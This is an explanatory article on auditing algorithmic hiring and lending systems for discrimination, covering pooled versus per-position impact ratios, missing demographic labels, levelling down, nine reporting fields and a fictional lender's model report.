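Pooling data can also hide discrimination, even when every label is correct. Suppose an employer uses one vendor's tools for ten jobs, and each job has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. For nine jobs, the tools select 60% of both groups. For the tenth, they select 60% of A and 36% of B, an impact ratio of 0.60. The pooled rates are 60% and 57.6%, a ratio of 0.96, so an audit of the pooled data shows no problem.

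*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026), a Stanford-led study, found this pattern in real data. The study covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. The games don't overtly reveal race, and pymetrics tries to debias each model it builds. Across all positions, its tools recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for all other racial groups were also above 0.8, in line with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers.

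The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. The affected positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tools had recommended these two groups at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

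Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it. Their results for Black applicants therefore cover 772 of the 1,746 positions. They probably undercounted the people affected, as they expect, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they couldn't check.

The study covers one vendor, and its data end in December 2022, before the New York law took effect. It doesn't show that any employer acted illegally, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. But it is strong evidence against relying on pooled ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and point out that DCWP's example appears to merge positions and even employers. Splitting the data by position makes each sample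 smaller, so an auditor will need more labels or have to report that some jobs had too few.

### Missing labels and ordinary variation

An audit may also compare several debiasing methods and recommend one. If the recommendation changes when some labels are missing, the missing labels may not be the cause, because recommendations can also change when the auditor repeats the same work.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured both effects. The benchmark uses American census survey data for four prediction tasks: income, employment, public health insurance and moving house. Each task has 28 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, and Tomar ran each division with five random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). This gives 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 combinations. In each one, a simulated auditor compared standard training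 with four other methods:

- Reweighing gives training examples different weights according to their group and outcome.
- Protected-group mixing adds artificial examples made by blending records from different groups.
- Feature mixing blends records from different states and years, without using group labels.
- Threshold optimisation sets a separate cut-off for each group to reduce the equalized odds gap.

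Tomar hid labels in ten ways, leaving between 0% and 80% of them visible. Three of the ten hid more labels for minorities than for the largest group. The auditor used each of four criteria to choose a method, including the smallest demographic parity gap and the highest worst-group accuracy.

Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. With every label visible, rerunning the audit with a different seed changed it in 53.8%. An auditor who published only the first figure would make missing labels look more disruptive than they were.

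Tomar hid labels only from training and from the methods that need them at prediction time, so this does not show that an audit can do without them. Unlike a real auditor with incomplete records, the simulated auditor always had everyone's true group when measuring the gaps and choosing a method. The comparison also favours the hidden-label runs, because they used the same people each time, while the reruns drew different samples. With the samples fixed, the reruns would probably have changed the recommendation less often.

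With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more often than in the reruns. But reweighing and protected-group mixing need group labels, and without them their results were identical to those of standard training in all 560 combinations. The auditor broke these ties alphabetically, so in many of the changes the recommended method had a different name but produced the same model. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%. A vendor that reports using reweighing without any group labels has therefore used standard training. The benchmark did not test methods designed for missing labels, such as ARL or Just Train Twice.

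### Levelling down

A gap can shrink because the model has become worse for one group without improving for the other, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a lender can approve 90% of the good borrowers in group A while approving 10% of the bad ones. For group B, whose records are less informative, it can approve only 70% of the good borrowers at the same false-positive rate. If it can't improve its predictions for B, the only way to equalise both rates at that level is to refuse more good borrowers from A. This reduces the equalized odds gap from 20 points to zero without helping anyone in B.

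Tomar found that, on average, threshold optimisation reduced the equalized odds gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points. It also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination. Part of this loss arose because the method optimises balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off combination.

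When a method narrowed the gap by race or sex, Tomar also checked whether results worsened for combinations of the two. With threshold optimisation, either the gap between combinations grew or the worst-off combination lost accuracy in 94.2% of cases. But two runs of standard training that differed only in their seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, and most of the threshold optimisation cases involved models that an auditor would reject. Only 1.7% of them met Tomar's main selection rule, which requires accuracy within one point of standard training's. Among those, the figure was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which could not be distinguished from the 55.0% baseline.

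An auditor can check for levelling down by publishing each group's results before and after debiasing, instead of only the gap between them.

### Nine reporting fields

Tomar turns these lessons into nine things an audit report should disclose, and says that none of them requires demographic data beyond what the institution already holds. That is true of an organisation with enough labels for evaluation, but one without any labels can't make the disclosures that matter most to the people affected.

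| Field | What to disclose | Possible with no group labels? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the auditor could have recommended | Yes |
| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, the accuracy loss allowed and how the auditor breaks ties | Yes |
| 3. Identical candidates | Which methods gave the same predictions | Yes |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the results change between seeds when all labels are present | No |
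| 5. Label availability | The share of people with labels and the number unknown | Yes |
| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups | Only how the organisation asked |
| 7. Gaps between combinations | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, beside those for each attribute | No |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy of any group, beside overall accuracy | No |
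| 9. Identity of the worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often this changes between runs | No |

The fourth field is a problem even for an organisation with some labels, because it requires rerunning the audit with every label. The organisation can instead rerun the audit on only the people whose groups it knows, and report that it did so.

Tomar notes that Local Law 144 already requires much of fields 5, 7 and 8, though the overlap with field 8 is loose because the law requires selection rates, not accuracy. The benchmark provides good reasons to include the fields, but Tomar has not yet tested whether regulators and other readers find them useful.

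### A model report

The following example is for a fictional British car lender that debiased its model without group labels. To evaluate the result, the lender asked applicants for their ethnicity, which British law allows for monitoring equal treatment.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Car-loan model, version 2. The audit covers all 20,000 applicants from January to June 2026, with no data from other products or lenders. |
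| Debiasing | The lender retrained the model's last layer on equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans. It used no group labels in training or tuning. |
| Selection rule | The lender compared the retrained model with standard training. It had decided in advance to reject the retrained model if accuracy on past loans fell by more than one point. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points. |
| Labels | The lender asked for ethnic group and sex before each decision. 18,000 applicants answered both questions and 2,000 did not. |

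| | Applicants | Approved by standard model | Approved by debiased model | Impact ratio, debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A men | 7,200 | 62% | 61% | 1.00 |
| Group A women | 7,200 | 60% | 59% | 0.97 |
| Group B men | 1,800 | 54% | 58% | 0.95 |
| Group B women | 1,800 | 46% | 52% | 0.85 |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 49% | 50% | – |

- Among applicants who answered, the demographic parity gap between A and B fell from 11 points to 5, with a margin of error of about 2 points on the final figure. Group B's approval rate rose by 5 points and group A's fell by 1.
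- The 2,000 unknown applicants could change this result. If they have the same ethnic mix as the others, the gap is between −2 and 11 points, where a negative figure favours B. With no assumption about their ethnicity, it is between −9 and 20 points.
- The lender trained each model five times with different seeds. The gap was 10 to 12 points with standard training and 4 to 7 with the debiased model. Group B women had the lowest approval rate in all ten runs.
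- The lender could not measure the equalized odds gap or worst-group accuracy, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

These figures support the claim that debiasing narrowed the approval gap among applicants who answered, but not that the model is free of bias. Although nine in ten people answered, the gap among all applicants could still be larger than 5 points.

If no one had answered, the lender could still give the overall approval rates and complete the first table except for the label counts. It might also use addresses and census data to estimate a range for the gap. Otherwise, it should write: "The lender has not measured how this model affects different ethnic groups."
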